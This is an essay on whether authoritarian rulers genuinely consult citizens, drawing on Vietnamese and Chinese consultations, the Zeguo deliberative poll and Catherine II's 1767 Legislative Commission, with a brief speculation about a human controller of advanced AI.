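The near-unanimous approval is hard to trust. Việt Nam News' *Constitutional amendments receive over 280 million opinions* (2025) reports that every proposed change won more than 99% approval, and includes a photograph of police officers showing residents how to give feedback. The Ministry of Public Security runs the identity app, according to The Vietnamese Magazine's *Việt Nam Has a New Constitution* (2025), so anyone who objected through it could hardly count on staying anonymous. When critics called the exercise a formality, Nhan Dan's *Profound institutional reform for the nation's future* described this as slander by "hostile forces".

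Still, the government responded to some of the criticism. The draft would have taken away local council deputies' right to question chief judges and prosecutors in their area. After the consultation, the government proposed keeping that right and reported broad support for it in the feedback. It also proposed keeping a rule that local people must have a say before the state redraws administrative boundaries. These changes cannot be credited to the public alone, because ministries and provincial authorities also sent reports, and The Vietnamese Magazine (2025) describes members of the National Assembly objecting to the loss of the right to question judges. On 16 June, 43 days after the process began, all 470 National Assembly members present voted for the amendments.

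A regime with no organised challenger can therefore go to great trouble to consult, which is evidence against the view that only embattled rulers do so. But the party was not secure in every way. The amendments abolished the district level of local government, alongside a plan to merge provinces, and the leaders needed officials throughout the country to carry out a reorganisation in which some of them would lose their positions. The consultation included 288,546 events in about a month, which may have served as much to explain the plan to officials and get them used to it as to hear from citizens.

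The government also asked narrow questions, about how the party should organise the state rather than what the state was for. According to VOV, Vietnam's state radio, the draft covered eight of the constitution's 120 articles, mostly on administrative structure. The eight did not include Article 4, which gives the Communist Party its leading role. The article that drew the most comments concerned the Fatherland Front, the umbrella body for officially approved organisations.

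### Chinese officials who answer complaints

China supplies the best evidence that unelected officials listen even when nobody is threatening them. *How institutionalized feedback works* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines 238,835 messages that people sent to the party secretaries of Chinese cities in 2020 and 2021 through the Local Leader Message Board, a centrally controlled website. Almost 98% of the messages received a reply. About 71% received a reply that gave specific information or described some action, and 15% received one indicating that officials had solved the problem.

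Complaints made up 37% of the messages and were more likely to get a concrete reply than questions, suggestions, thanks and requests for help. The odds were about 42% higher for a complaint, holding constant the length and topic of the message and the characteristics of the city and its leader. If 70% of other messages got a concrete reply, about 77% of complaints would. Some replies may have been for show, since the researchers coded what officials wrote and could not check what they did.

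Wang and colleagues argue that these complaints posed no direct threat to stability. People who want to make trouble tend to use social media, and censors would probably remove a dangerous message from an official site. But officials still had some fear of unrest. About 41% of the messages contained at least one word associated with street protests, and officials gave those messages slightly better replies. Keywords are a crude measure, though, and many of these messages were surely harmless.

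The researchers also tried to explain why complaints got better treatment. The negative feelings in them accounted for 6.7% of the effect, which fits the idea that the state wants to hear bad news. Officials' wish to avoid risk accounted for between 1.4% and 3.3%. Legitimacy did not help explain the effect, because although messages from people who presented themselves as humble subjects in distress got better replies, complaints were less likely than other messages to take this form. About nine-tenths of the effect remains unexplained.

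Whether this is evidence about secure rulers depends on whom these officials had to fear. A city's party secretary had little to fear from the residents who wrote to him, because they could not vote him out and a single complaint about a property certificate would not bring him down. But he was quite insecure in relation to his superiors, who might read the residents' messages. They appointed him, assessed his work and could punish him if complaints went unanswered or turned into unrest.

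A second dataset supports this reading. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 157,221 messages posted in 2019 to a website run locally in Wuhan. The odds of a concrete reply were still higher for complaints than for other messages, but only by about 13%, and officials were no more likely to solve the problem. The researchers conclude that the centrally run board had more influence over local officials. The two sites differ in other ways, and the researchers had to identify the Wuhan complaints by keyword, so the comparison is only suggestive.

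The national leaders are much more secure than the city secretaries, and they have kept the board running. They use it to supervise local officials, whose reports they have good reason to distrust. They could still have this motive if they did not fear a revolt, as long as they governed through people who might steal, lie or neglect their work. The motive also depends on complaints being a good way to learn what those people are doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that as digital surveillance improves, the government may have less need to answer citizens to keep them supplying information.

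## Can consultation earn legitimacy without changing any decision?

A ruler who consults the public for legitimacy may only need people to believe that he reads their replies, whereas one who consults to check on his officials has to read them. If that belief is enough, the argument from legitimacy fails at its last step, because the ruler can win approval without letting anyone influence his decisions.

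Consultation might earn legitimacy without changing any decision because, according to the psychological theory of *procedural justice*, people judge an authority by how it reaches decisions as well as by whether they like the results. Tom Tyler, the psychologist best known for the theory, argued that people who see an authority as legitimate obey it "out of obligation rather than out of fear of punishment". Letting people speak can make a procedure seem fair because it suggests that somebody has considered their difficulties. Esaiasson et al. quote a similar idea from the political scientist David Easton, who thought that people whose demands fail are less frustrated if they know they aren't being ignored.

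The theory concerns how a procedure seems to the people subject to it, so a sham consultation might work as well as a genuine one until they found out. Some research on constitution-making supports this. *Fair Process Matters* reports that taking part in drafting a constitution by itself did little to increase people's support for it, while broader signs of a fair process increased support significantly. The researchers concluded that participation can raise support regardless of how much it changes the text.

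### An experiment with Vietnamese firms

The most detailed evidence from an authoritarian state comes from a field experiment that Malesky and Taussig describe in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close government ties, and used a real draft regulation on hazardous chemicals. It included rules on storing reactive chemicals apart, providing washbasins and keeping welders away from storehouses. Vietnam's labour ministry estimated at the time that fewer than 10% of private firms followed worker-safety rules, according to J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*.

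The researchers randomly divided 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi into three groups, and visited them between October 2014 and January 2015.

- The *placebo group* (388 firms) watched a video about the association's efforts to collect firms' opinions on draft rules. It did not mention the chemicals regulation.
- The *information group* (295 firms) received the draft and a summary of its 11 most demanding clauses, and watched a video explaining them.
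- The *comment group* (517 firms) received the same information, and then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it.

Comparing the second and third groups shows whether being asked has any effect beyond the effect of learning about the rule. About 13 months later, the researchers surveyed the firms again and offered each a free visit from a chemical-safety auditor. The auditors did not know what the experiment was testing.

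In the comment group, the share of firms agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose by 24 percentage points, from about 50% to 73%. It rose by 17 points, from 52% to 69%, among firms that weren't asked for comments, so being asked added about 7 points. Some of the other 17 points may have come from the video about consultation and the offer of free advice, which presented the government in an unusually good light.

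Firms in the comment group were also more willing to let the auditors in, by 8 to 10 percentage points. Information alone made no difference. Willingness to admit auditors is better evidence than the survey answers, because opening a factory to an inspector with government connections carries some risk. However, Malesky and Taussig had not listed factory access among the outcomes in their preregistered plan.

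They also report that the comment group complied with 42% of the relevant clauses on average, compared with 36% in the placebo group. To calculate these figures, the researchers assumed that the 38% of firms that turned the auditors away complied with none of the clauses, reasoning that these firms probably had something to hide.

The higher compliance could therefore be mostly a result of the greater access. Firms that admitted the auditors complied with 61% of the clauses on average. If consultation persuades nine more firms in every hundred to admit them, and these firms also score 61%, the average for the whole group rises by about 5.5 points (0.09 × 61), even if no factory has become safer. Malesky and Taussig's main estimate of the effect on compliance is also 5.5 points, and in their own checks it disappears if the firms that refused were complying with about 60% of the clauses. They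 found a difference of around 6 points in districts where nearly every firm admitted the auditors, which suggests that some of the improvement was real, but their sample there was only 207 firms and they could not rule out chance.

### How little the government had to change

About 72% of the firms in the comment group said nothing specific enough for the government to use. The effect did not depend on the other 28%, because the estimated effects grew when the researchers dropped the firms that had made substantive comments, along with similar firms from the other groups. The comments led directly to only three changes in the regulation. A year later, 42% of the comment group did not remember ever hearing of the draft, yet the group as a whole was still more cooperative.

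The government in the experiment did respond to comments, so the result does not quite show that a ruler can get cooperation by asking for comments and then doing as he likes. The association passed the comments to the drafting committee, and every firm in the comment group later received a report that listed the changes made so far and answered some of the comments. Firms with substantive comments also got individual replies.

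Malesky and Taussig sent the same report to 97 firms in the information group and found that it had no effect by itself, so the report alone is unlikely to have won over the comment group. But the study doesn't show how firms would have reacted if the government had asked for their views and then not responded. They had hoped to randomize the government's response, but dropped the idea because too few firms had made usable comments. Studies of citizens' assemblies in democracies had a similar gap. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) point out in *Scaling Up?* that earlier work had not considered the harm a government might do by rejecting an assembly's recommendations.

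The experiment also measured a narrow kind of legitimacy. Malesky and Taussig asked about regulators' understanding of business because they expected dishonest answers to any question about the Communist Party's right to rule. A manager may decide that the labour ministry understands business and still hold the same view of the party.

A smaller experiment suggests that a ruler who ignored the comments altogether would lose some approval for the rules. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, asked 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City about actual revisions to a regulation. Managers who learned that other firms had contributed thought state regulation less corrupt, though they did not think better of the particular revisions. But they were 21% more likely to approve of a revision that came from other firms rather than the usual drafting process, even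 when nobody had told them its source. This happened mainly when the researchers had prompted them to think about worker safety. A sham consultation could make regulation seem less corrupt, but it could not produce the higher approval of revisions, which came from better rules.

### Who finds it convincing

The political scientist Rory Truex tested whether people in China think better of the regime when they learn that it has opened a channel for their views. His *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017) describes a survey experiment in which he showed some internet users, chosen at random, the online portals through which the National People's Congress, the national legislature, invites participation. Those who saw the portals reported more satisfaction with the regime and were more likely to feel that the government was responsive, but these effects appeared only among less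 educated people who were excluded from politics.

The Vietnamese experiment similarly worked best on small and medium-sized firms, which have little access to policymakers. People in this position may value even a minor channel because they have no other. Better-connected people can compare it with the channels they already use, and better-educated people may be more sceptical of official claims. Either way, a ruler should not expect portals to win over the lawyers, engineers and officials he particularly relies on. A consultation aimed at his staff would probably have to offer them more.

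Online portals are also much cheaper than sending people to visit 1,200 firms. In *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, Taussig and Malesky doubt that the benefits they found from in-person consultation would survive a move online, where participants may not feel that anyone is listening. Truex's results suggest that some of the benefit can survive, at least for a while and for part of the population.

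### When people notice that nobody is listening

Hollow consultation can also make people less cooperative. Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms*, found that Vietnamese firms that helped design a regulation were more likely to comply with it only if they saw the government as responsive. If they did not, they were less likely to comply than if they had not taken part.

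An earlier analysis by Malesky, in *The Vietnam Provincial Competitiveness Index 2013*, gives a sense of the size of the effect, using a survey of 8,093 private firms. About 18% of the firms had commented on a draft regulation, and more than a third of those had neither received a reply nor seen their comment used. Malesky measured compliance by the share of full-time workers who had formal contracts. Compared with similar firms that had never commented, this share was about 3 percentage points lower in the ignored firms and about 2 points higher in firms that had received a reply. The ignored firms also thought worse of their provincial government, and more of them believed that officials used regulations to extract bribes.

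Being ignored may well cause resentment, but these data are weak evidence that it makes firms break the law. This was a survey, not an experiment, so the grievance may have come first. An owner who already despised the government might be more likely both to break labour law and to remember that nobody answered him. The firms also reported their own compliance. One result in the same analysis points the other way. Ignored firms were about 5 points more likely than firms that had never commented to have a trade union, which Malesky used as a second measure of compliance.

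Unmet expectations may explain the resentment. The University of Sydney's *Do online consultations make citizens more satisfied with local democracy* (2024) reports that the people who got most involved and made many proposals were, on average, less satisfied at the end, probably because they had expected their efforts to achieve more. It also reports that the result of a consultation influenced people's attitudes more than the process did.

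That seems to contradict the finding about constitutions, but both could be right if people who watch a consultation react differently from people who put work into it. Onlookers can judge only how the process looks, while someone who has spent three evenings writing a proposal will check whether it had any effect. In Vietnam, most firms in the comment group made little effort and were easily pleased, whereas the firms in the survey had made a special effort to comment.

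A ruler who wanted only approval would therefore do well to keep participation shallow, with short questionnaires and plenty of publicity. Value deliberation needs nearly the opposite. He would be most likely to disappoint the people who think hardest about what a society should pursue.

### How long a ritual could last

All of this evidence covers short periods. Malesky and Taussig followed firms for little more than a year, through one regulation. They ask how long firms would keep believing they had a voice if the government treated consultation as "only window dressing".

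The answer depends on how quickly people can learn that their comments make no difference. Suppose a factory owner starts out thinking the government is equally likely to be listening or only pretending to. He comments once a year, and the government never adopts his comments. If a government that listened would adopt 30% of comments, his estimate of the chance that it is listening should fall from 50% to 14% after five years, and to 3% after ten.

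When thousands of people comment, however, even a sincere government can adopt only a few of their suggestions. If a sincere government would adopt 2% of them, then after ten years of failure the owner should still think there is a 45% chance that his government listens. After fifty years the chance is still 27%, so he could comment for his whole career without finding out whether it does.

Someone who could collect everyone's experiences would detect an empty consultation much faster than a single participant could. About 145 firms made substantive comments in the Vietnamese experiment. If the government had ignored all of them, an observer who knew this and expected a sincere government to adopt 2% of comments would go from 50% to about 5% confidence that the government was sincere after just one consultation. An empty consultation can therefore remain convincing for decades only if participants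 cannot compare experiences or nobody dares to publish the comparison, though the ruler's own officials would still see the totals.

The ruler could avoid this problem by making a few concessions. If he adopted three of the 145 comments, matching the three changes the Vietnamese firms achieved, his record would look the same as a sincere government's. He would be sincere about details such as washbasins, but he would deceive people by letting them assume he was equally open to persuasion about the aims of the state, which he had never put up for discussion.

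The decisions would also have to remain tolerable. Malesky and Taussig point out that the owners of small firms often work on site and could die in a chemical fire, so they had their own reasons to follow the regulation. Consultation only had to make them a little more willing. It might do much less for people a ruler had ordered to give up their land or their religion. These experiments did not test that.

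A ritual can also continue long after people have stopped believing in it. Like a plebiscite with an unbelievable result, it may still discourage opponents, but it no longer persuades anyone that the ruler has a right to govern. A ruler who wants real legitimacy has to worry about this loss of belief, which preference falsification will make hard for him to see.

A ruler has most reason to worry about the resentment of people he ignores while they can still withhold their compliance. The Vietnamese firms could keep auditors out or employ workers without contracts, and the government had few inspectors, so it had a practical reason to send replies and make the occasional change. If a ruler did not need willing compliance, resentment would do him very little harm, and he would have less reason to keep even the ritual of consultation convincing.

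## When has consultation under authoritarian rule involved real deliberation?

The Vietnamese firms that commented on the chemicals regulation answered a questionnaire on their own premises, and none had to defend its view to anyone who disagreed. A long reflection would need real deliberation. Some local officials in China have come fairly close to that, and researchers have studied one of their experiments in unusual detail.

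### Persuasion without democracy

*Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) argues that deliberation and democracy are separate, though they usually occur together and most theorists of deliberation assume that it needs democracy. Democracy gives people some means of influencing decisions that affect them, such as votes and rights. Deliberation requires only that reasons can persuade people. A mayor whom nobody can vote out may still move a road because a resident shows him that it will flood.

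*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) defines deliberative influence partly by what it excludes: threats, payments, appeals to religious or traditional authority, and deceit. A villager who accepts a dam because he is afraid of the police chief has obeyed a command, but if an engineer has convinced him that the dam will prevent floods, deliberation has influenced him, even if the party alone decides whether to build it. The paper concedes that deliberation works better with democratic protections, since people argue badly with an official who controls their income. It may also be hard to tell persuasion from pressure in practice. *Authoritarian deliberation revisited* (He and Wagenaar, 2018) says that "soft coercion" accompanies much authoritarian deliberation in China.

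He and Warren think Chinese officials allow deliberation mostly for strategic reasons, although Confucian ideas of duty may also matter. From the late 1970s the Communist Party justified its rule by economic growth. Market reforms then produced business owners who could obstruct policies and a better-educated public that expected more. Deliberation gives officials information and draws discontent into meetings that the party controls. It can also protect officials from suspicions of bribery and spread the blame for painful decisions. But He and Warren think it gives the state usable legitimacy only if it includes the people whose cooperation the state needs and those people believe they had some influence. All of these strategic motives depend on the ruler needing something from other people.

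### The Zeguo poll

In 2005, Zeguo, a manufacturing township in the eastern Chinese city of Wenling, had about 120,000 permanent residents and about as many migrants. Local officials had listed thirty public works that would cost 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to have only 40 million to spend.

Zeguo township's party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had volunteered at a workshop to try the Deliberative Poll, a method developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, according to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*. The method is meant to find out what a representative group of people would think if they had time to learn about a question and discuss it. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked in Zeguo.

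1. *Sample.* The organisers drew 275 residents at random from the household register, and 269 of them completed a first questionnaire. It asked them to rate the importance of each project from 0 to 10.
2. *Briefing.* Experts wrote material that gave arguments for and against each project. Participants received it ten days before the meeting, according to the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith, in *Exercising the Power of the Purse?*
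3. *Small groups.* On 9 April 2005, 257 people came for the day, for which the organisers paid them 50 yuan (about $6) each. They split into sixteen groups to discuss the projects and agree on questions for the experts. Local schoolteachers led the groups, after training in how to hide their own opinions.
4. *Questions to experts.* The groups came together to put their questions to panels of experts with competing views, and the day alternated between small groups and these larger sessions.
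5. *Second questionnaire.* Participants rated the projects again in confidence, and 235 completed this stage.
6. *Decision.* On 30 April the government took the results to the local people's congress, which approved them by 84 votes to 7, with one abstention.

The township then built the twelve projects that participants had rated highest, and none of the others. *Public Consultation through Deliberation in China* describes this as the first Deliberative Poll that a government both ran and implemented.

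The average ratings of about a dozen of the thirty projects changed by more than chance would easily explain. This table gives some of the larger changes.

| Project | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage sewage treatment for the whole town | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Sewage treatment, Danyan | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road through many villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Rebuilding Donghe Road | 7.1 | 5.8 |
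| Wenchang Park, second stage | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Support tended to rise for projects that would benefit the whole township and fall for those that would help only a few villages. The correlation between how widely a project's benefits would spread and how much its rating rose was 0.66. Participants answered 31% of factual questions about the township correctly before the poll and 42% afterwards, and those who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. The better-off did not seem to dominate, since average opinion moved away from the initial view of business owners and merchants on eight of ten groups of projects.

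### How much depended on the discussion?

The averages that Fishkin and colleagues published show that ten of the twelve winning projects were already in the top twelve before the meeting. Discussion replaced two road schemes with a model street and some environmental works for industrial zones. Fewsmith writes that the second rankings differed dramatically from the first. The order did change, but a careful survey without discussion would have produced nearly the same list of winners.

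The gap between the residents and the officials was much bigger. Jiang had expected support for roads and for projects that would improve the town's image, but eight of the ten environmental projects ranked in the top ten, and only one of the seventeen road projects did. Fewsmith's *Participatory Budgeting* lists things the officials "never thought", including that their ways of collecting public opinion could be so flawed. Jiang seems to have changed course mainly because he learned what people wanted, not because somebody argued him out of a firm belief. He also may not have given up anything he cared about, since he could have expected residents to want roads without wanting them himself.

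Jiang gave up some control when he and his colleagues committed to funding the projects that participants rated highest. Fishkin and colleagues consider that commitment effectively binding, although the congress still had to approve the projects. Jiang said, "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back." He explained that people would accept the choices more readily, so the government could carry them out more easily. By contrast, villagers in a nearby town had blocked roads and rioted after the town gave land to chemical plants without consulting anyone.

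The poll was an imperfect measure of the township's opinion. Two-thirds of the participants were men, because households could choose who answered. Chen (2020), in *Wenling City Deliberative Poll*, notes the criticism that the poll left out migrant workers, who made up about half of the township's residents.

### Stability or democracy?

He and Warren thought authoritarian deliberation could develop in two ways. It might stabilise the regime, because officials would settle disputes one place and one policy at a time, weakening the demand for elections. Or it might gradually make the regime democratic, because people who had been consulted would come to expect it and officials would find established procedures hard to abolish. Deliberation would also have to include more of the people a decision affected, or those left out would not accept the result. When discussion failed to produce agreement,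 officials would increasingly have to hold a vote. They considered democratisation the less likely outcome and knew of no regime that had become democratic this way.

Something like the democratic path did begin in Wenling. Zeguo held another poll in 2006, after which Jiang appointed an official for environmental affairs. In 2008, Zeguo opened its whole budget to discussion. Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, reported that 196 randomly selected residents discussed a budget of 248.5 million yuan. One of them said the budget was more detailed than his own account book. Most of the deputies to the local congress watched the discussion and then adjusted the budget, which passed by only six votes. By 2010, all of Wenling's townships had adopted some form of budget consultation, according to Beijing Review (2015), a state magazine.

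From 2005, the congress in the neighbouring township of Xinhe questioned officials about the budget and proposed amendments. A new party secretary saw no need for this, and in January 2007 the congress passed the budget without much discussion, apparently in a single day. Deputies complained, and scholars, journalists and the city's congress supported them. The secretary restored the practice that April. A year later, deputies from one district walked out over school funding, and the organisers had to improvise a debate because their rules only let deputies question officials.

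This supports He and Warren's idea that people resist losing a say once they have had one. But Fewsmith points out that almost all of Xinhe's deputies were village officials and entrepreneurs, whose goodwill a party secretary needs. Ordinary residents may also have some leverage. *The limits of authoritarian rule* (Niu and Wagenaar, 2018) describes a village redevelopment in which officials tried to cut short the deliberation that the law required. They met stiff resistance, including a "participation strike", which works only if officials need people to take part.

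The democratic path did not extend to the national government. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, tightened control over universities, dissidents and the party itself. But the party issued directives in 2013 and 2015 encouraging "consultative democracy". Baogang He and Mark Warren found 193 official documents on public hearings in a Chinese legal database for 2001, 1,833 for 2010 and 1,476 for 2016. Local forums also came to cover harder subjects, such as compensation for seized land. He and Warren concluded in 2017 that the regime was becoming more authoritarian while making more use of deliberation.

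That looks much more like the first path than the second. It does not show that deliberation kept the regime stable, since economic growth and more effective policing could have done so without it.

### Revising the Charity Law

China's Charity Law is a test of deliberation above the local level. In *Listening and Learning*, the political scientist Jessica Teets compares the drafting of the law in 2015–16 with its revision in 2022–23. People could try to influence the law by commenting online, accepting an invitation to a private consultation, publicising their views in the media, or attending a conference that would send a joint report to the government.

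Teets thinks the conferences came closest to deliberation. An online comment went from one person to an official, and nobody else saw it. At a conference, charities, lawyers, academics and often officials went through the draft together. Many of them came to learn about the law, and some left with new concerns. The final report could therefore contain ideas that separate comments would not have produced.

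The experts had some success. They wanted the government to make it easier for charities to raise money from the public, and under the revised law a charity had to wait one year instead of two before applying for permission. One organisation, the China Foundation Forum, found two of its recommendations in the second draft almost word for word. But successive drafts also gave more attention to which level of government should supervise charities, a subject the experts had hardly raised. The experts then began discussing it and dropped earlier topics such as tax. A representative of the forum told Teets that a suggestion "too advanced for the times" would fail however many people supported it.

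Teets argues that under Xi the government has come to prefer private consultations and individual comments, which give it less complete advice. Her evidence for a decline in deliberation is mixed. She interviewed people at only five organisations, and found that they could attend more organised meetings during the revision than during the original drafting. But they thought private consultations had the most influence, and only well-connected groups received invitations. Her counts of how often each topic appeared cannot show whether the experts persuaded the government or raised what they knew it would accept.

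### Replies that solve nothing

Far more people deal with the Chinese state through complaints than through conferences. Wang and colleagues found that city officials answered almost every message on the national message board, but the researchers could judge only what the officials wrote. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) looked more closely at one urban district of about 1.1 million people, drawing on 861 online petitions and interviews with 28 petition-office officials and 22 petitioners.

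The district completed 91% of cases but resolved only 32.4% of the environmental complaints, which were the most common kind. One official explained that a case is usually complete once the office has told the petitioner the outcome, whatever it is. Officials who used the district's petition app had to reply within seven days or face discipline, but they did not have to solve the problem by then. Residents who asked the government to remove chemical plants emitting toxic gases received a reply about a suspended housing project for farmers. The true figures may be worse, because the district published only petitions that were not politically sensitive.

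Hu and colleagues call this "mechanical responsiveness". Officials do what their superiors can measure, and doing more can be risky. One petition officer, Ms Fang, worked in an office that had helped to recover the unpaid wages of more than 130 migrant workers. One worker wanted his money sooner than the agreement promised, and complained about her attitude. Her superiors disciplined her, and she concluded that officials should be "cold and neutral" towards petitioners. National leaders want complaints so that they can supervise officials like Ms Fang, but their pressure gives those officials good reason to avoid real conversations with petitioners.

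### Guided voice

Rongxin Li's *Consulter sans débattre en Chine* (2026) calls China's consultation system as a whole "guided voice", meaning that the state invites people to speak, then filters, sorts and directs what they say. The state gains information and a reputation for solving problems, but citizens gain no means of governing together. Li proposes judging any consultation on five dimensions.

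- *Openness of access*: how many channels people have and how easily they can use them.
- *Procedural autonomy*: how independent the process is of the state.
- *Fidelity of transmission*: how well contributions reach the officials who can act on them.
- *Binding force*: how far contributions constrain the final decision.
- *Accountability*: whether officials face established consequences for ignoring what people say.

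China's consultation system is widely accessible and often gets practical results, but it does little to bind officials or hold them accountable. Li's main example is 12345, a hotline that handles tens of millions of calls a year.

He rejects the word "deliberation" because callers do not exchange reasons with one another and nobody expects them to change their minds. They only have to describe a problem clearly enough for an official to classify it. He also rejects "sham" because the organiser of a sham decides the outcome beforehand, whereas people who call the hotline do get their drains repaired and their pension disputes settled. Hu and colleagues' findings suggest that he may overestimate how often this happens, though they studied petitions in a different place.

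Li argues that the system limits debate because citizens speak to the state but not to each other. Offices handle each complaint separately, so a hundred people with the same grievance may never find out that they could make a common demand. The system also changes what the complaint is about. Li imagines someone reporting that a factory has poisoned the local water for three years and that no official has reacted. Staff, or increasingly software, may record this as a medium-urgency environmental complaint and send it to the relevant department. The department may even clean up the water, but the accusation that officials neglected their duty has been lost without anyone censoring it.

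He also suggests that people who use these channels for years learn to make only demands that an office can process. He acknowledges that his evidence for this is indirect. If he is right, a ruler who invited such people to discuss the purpose of the state might find they had little practice in thinking about it.

Li's account fits hotlines and petitions much better than it fits Zeguo, where residents spoke to each other and some changed their minds. Zeguo is almost the reverse of the hotline on his five dimensions. Only 275 people had access, but their ratings decided what the township built. Accountability was weak in both cases, and Zeguo's residents could not have removed Jiang if he had broken his promise.

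### Four conditions

None of these consultations meets all four conditions of genuineness.

| | Value questions on the agenda | Dissent safe | Result not fixed beforehand | Result can change the ruler's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeguo poll | Only indirectly | Yes, on the projects | Yes, within the officials' list | No, but it decided spending |
| Charity Law | Only about charities | Mostly, within limits | Partly | No, but it changed some rules |
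| Petitions and hotlines | No | For practical complaints | In individual cases | No |

The Zeguo poll involved values to a modest extent. People had to weigh their own village's interests against the township's, and clean water against an attractive park. They could disagree safely because they rated the projects in confidence and none of the choices challenged the party. Critics who accepted Mao's invitation to speak freely in the Hundred Flowers campaign had no such protection. The Zeguo participants could not, however, propose that residents choose their own party secretary.

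A case that He and Warren mention comes nearer to a dispute about ends. Officials in Huizhou used a modified Deliberative Poll to deal with petitions from women who had married outside their villages and wanted an equal share of village wealth. Whether a woman should lose her share because of her marriage is a question of justice, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on the facts. The party could hold the discussion without risking its own position.

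### Would a controller be indifferent about values?

Authoritarian rulers seem to allow the freest deliberation when they would accept any likely result. Leaders in Beijing had little reason to care whether Zeguo built a sewage works or a road. Jiang may have cared somewhat more, but his officials had written the list, so the township had been willing to build anything on it.

A rough calculation illustrates why the stakes matter. Suppose a ruler gains 5 from a consultation whose result he promises to accept, because people cooperate more afterwards, and there is a 40% chance that they will choose something other than his favourite. If he would lose 3 from that choice, as he might with public works, his expected loss is 1.2, which is less than his gain, so he should consult them. If there is the same chance that they will vote to end his rule, and he would lose 1,000 from that, his expected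 loss is 400 and he should refuse.

A controller of advanced AI might be rich enough to have very little at stake in most decisions. If he mainly wants comfort, safety and a long life for himself and his family, a tiny fraction of his resources would be enough. He could let everyone else decide what to do with the rest, including questions of value far larger than any Chinese township has discussed, such as whether to settle other star systems or create new kinds of minds.

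However, a controller who doesn't care about the result still needs a reason to ask. Jiang's poll made governing easier for him, but a secure controller might gain almost nothing from one. If the benefit in the example falls from 5 to 0.5, consultation is no longer worthwhile even for public works. He should consult only if his loss from the wrong choice would be less than 1.25. For consultation to remain worthwhile, his wealth would have to reduce what he has at stake at least as fast as his security reduces what he gains from people's cooperation.

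A ruler's willingness to let others decide also depends on what he wants. A person can have enough houses, but someone who wants everyone to follow the true religion, or wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible, has a stake in how people use every resource. Greater wealth would give him more to lose by letting others decide. China's experience is discouraging, because its leaders became less willing to let people discuss multiparty democracy between Zeguo's first poll and 2017, even as the country grew far richer.

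Perhaps the most likely form of latitude is a larger version of Zeguo's list, in which the controller puts his own power and a few cherished values beyond discussion and lets people argue freely about everything else. This could be very valuable if he reserved only a little. But he would reserve the matters he felt most strongly about, so nobody could correct his mistakes about them. A ruler who shared Aristotle's view of slavery, and cared about it enough, could allow honest debate on every subject except slavery.

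## Have unelected rulers ever opened questions of value to debate?

In 1767 Catherine II of Russia convened an assembly that ended up debating serfdom, which bound peasants to a landowner's estate in conditions close to slavery. She had more doubts about serfdom than most of the people she consulted, so the ruler was not the main obstacle to moral progress in this case. Mao's China, the Catholic Church and Communist Cuba have also let people debate ends as well as means. The outcomes varied widely. In one case the Church reversed its doctrine, and in another participants were sent to labour camps.

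### Catherine II and the serfs

Catherine took the throne in 1762, when guards regiments helped her overthrow her husband, Peter III. She was a German princess with no hereditary claim, and many foreign observers considered her a usurper. No voter could remove her, but the guards could have overthrown her too. She also needed the nobles, who served as her army's officers and governed most of the countryside.

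In December 1766 Catherine II of Russia announced a commission to draft a new code of laws, since the existing one dated from 1649. According to the Presidential Library's *Catherine II published the Manifesto on the establishment of the Ulozheniye Commission*, nobles, townspeople, Cossacks and personally free peasants all chose deputies, who brought written lists of their electors' "needs and shortcomings". Serfs on private estates had no deputies. The deputies received a salary and immunity from punishment, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Reforms of Catherine the Great*.

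Catherine II wrote the Legislative Commission of 1767 a long Instruction on the principles of good law. Zaretsky (2017), in *I Write on Human Skin*, finds that 294 of its first 526 articles were copied word for word from the French philosopher Montesquieu, and slightly more than a hundred were taken from the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria. The Instruction condemned torture and endorsed the presumption of innocence. It also settled one question of value before anyone could raise it, which was whether Russia should have an absolute ruler. Article 9 of *The Instructions of Catherine II to the Legislative Commission of 1767* reads "The Sovereign is absolute", and article 11 adds that any other form of government would have ruined Russia.

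DenBeste's *Instruction, Legislative Commission of Catherine II* reports that Catherine's draft of the Instruction would have limited servitude to six years and let serfs save enough to buy their freedom. After showing the draft to advisers and a few deputies, she cut these proposals and nearly everything else about serfdom before the full body of deputies saw it. Her own record on serfdom was also mixed, since a 1765 decree in *Catherine II of Russia, Two Decrees* let landowners send serfs to penal labour.

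Serfdom came up in Catherine's commission anyway. According to the historian Presnyakov's *Дворянский и крестьянский вопрос в Екатерининской комиссии*, landowners complained about runaway serfs and asked for measures to stop them. A deputy from one of the towns suggested asking why so many ran away, and whether excessive dues, constant labour and undeserved beatings had something to do with it. Other commoners supported him, and so did a few nobles, which infuriated other nobles. The commission's chairman later wrote that some deputies had proposed abolishing serfdom, but Presnyakov finds that none did, and that they asked only for legal limits on the landowners' power.

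Almost all the nobles opposed letting a landowner turn a serf village into a free one, even if he wanted to. They argued that peasants without a master's care would ruin themselves and the social order. Many commoners attacked the nobles' monopoly on serfs, but mainly because they wanted to own some too. One merchant, arguing that nobles should stay out of manufacturing, described peasants weeping as they hauled timber, unpaid, to build a noble's factory.

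More than 200 of the 565 deputies spoke, but the chairman never put a resolution to a vote, and the debates led to no decisions. The assembly spent 36 sittings on laws about merchants and 11 on the privileges of the Baltic provinces. It passed the deputies' remarks to small committees that were free to ignore them. The government watched these committees closely and often told them which outsiders to invite.

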